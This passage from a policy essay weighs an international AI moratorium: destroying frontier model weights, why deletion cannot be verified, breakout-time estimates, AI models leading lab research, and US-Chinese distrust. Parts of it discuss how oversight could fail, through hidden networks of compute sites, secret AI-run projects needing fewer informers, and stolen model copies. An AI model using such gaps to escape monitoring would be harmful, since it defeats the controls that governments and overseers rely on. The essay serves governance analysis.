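The author's instinct was that governments should destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1 models. This would set everyone back, but at most to the best downloadable models, which the author put six to eight months behind. The author also thought self-improving AI was only one to two years away. Together, these estimates give a breakout time of roughly 1.5 to 2.7 years, so destroying the weights might not reach even the lower target without tighter limits on chips.

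Verification would be a bigger difficulty. A model with a trillion weights fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could watch a company delete its copies but could not prove that nobody had kept one. If an honest lab deleted its best model, a dishonest government might end up with the only copy. That government would still need many chips to get much use from it, so counting chips matters more than watching deletions.

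Somebody would also have to estimate the breakout time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists as an open question how long different actors would need to reach a given capability from different starting points. The people best placed to answer that question work at the labs, and they would benefit from an estimate that let them keep their models.

### When part of the skill is in the model

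The proposal to destroy weights treats models as part of a lab's capacity to resume, and at the leading labs they already are. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's research its models do. 凤凰网 reported that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, and did none of it entirely alone.

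Anthropic based the measure on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how staff had done them, and a separate Claude model rated how far each kind of task was automated, so the company was relying on its own product to assess that product. METR's outside assessment is consistent with the result, though. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

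A stored AI model will be as good at research in twenty years as it is today, provided someone keeps chips and software that can run it. This kind of hedge would therefore not fade the way the skill of making Fogbank, a warhead material, did. Governments could not count on a long halt to erode the labs' abilities, as some supporters of abolition hoped would happen to weapons skills. But neither country would have to fear losing its abilities faster than its rival.

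People still supply an important part of the skill. Favaro and Clark wrote that Claude remained much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying them out. In one test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude what to do next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. When the researcher had already chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. If good judgement stays with experienced staff, a lab that lost them would resume more slowly, even if it kept all its models. It is unclear how long labs will depend on people for this judgement.

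Anyone who has a model's file can copy it, so its skill at AI research can also spread in a way that a weapons designer's experience cannot. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that if systems able to help with AI research spread, a coordinated pause would be harder because more groups could do advanced development. Closing a lab and finding its staff other jobs would do little about a copy that a government or a thief already had.

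Models could also make informers a weaker safeguard. A secret project that used AI for most of its research would need fewer scientists, so fewer people might report it. It would still need workers to install and maintain its chips. MIRI estimates that a hidden network of small sites would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and thinks nobody could be sure that all the technicians would keep quiet.

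### What Americans and Chinese say about each other's labs

Neither government appears to have said publicly how it would view the other's labs during a moratorium. The available evidence is how officials responded to calls for a slowdown, and they may have been responding to who made the calls or to the chip controls that came with them.

The most direct Chinese expert view comes from Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers in Shanghai. They argue that companies could say they had slowed down while still improving their models internally, and that there is no agreed way to check. They point out that in May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified military networks. They think this moves leading AI work into places that outsiders can't see.

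They also doubt Anthropic's motives. The company called for the option of a pause three days after filing confidentially to go public, and released two new models five days after the call. Its staff were reportedly helping the National Security Agency with offensive cyber operations. Readers who accept this account would probably see an American lab kept open for "safety research" as a national security asset. But the researchers were assessing one company's proposal, and do not say whether inspections or a different treaty would change their view.

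Chinese officials reacted sharply in September when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an AI slowdown. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that his essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a plan to contain China.

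American statements show similar distrust. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, although he said that slowing AI globally would require China's cooperation. President Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins." A few days before the essay appeared, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

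Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to advanced chips. Her question also applies to retained labs. Both countries could keep their researchers and models under such restrictions, but the American labs would have far more chips to use if the agreement failed. By Gan's reasoning, limiting China's chips would give the United States more time to respond to a Chinese breakout, but it would also give China less reason to comply, because the United States would have a greater advantage in any later race.
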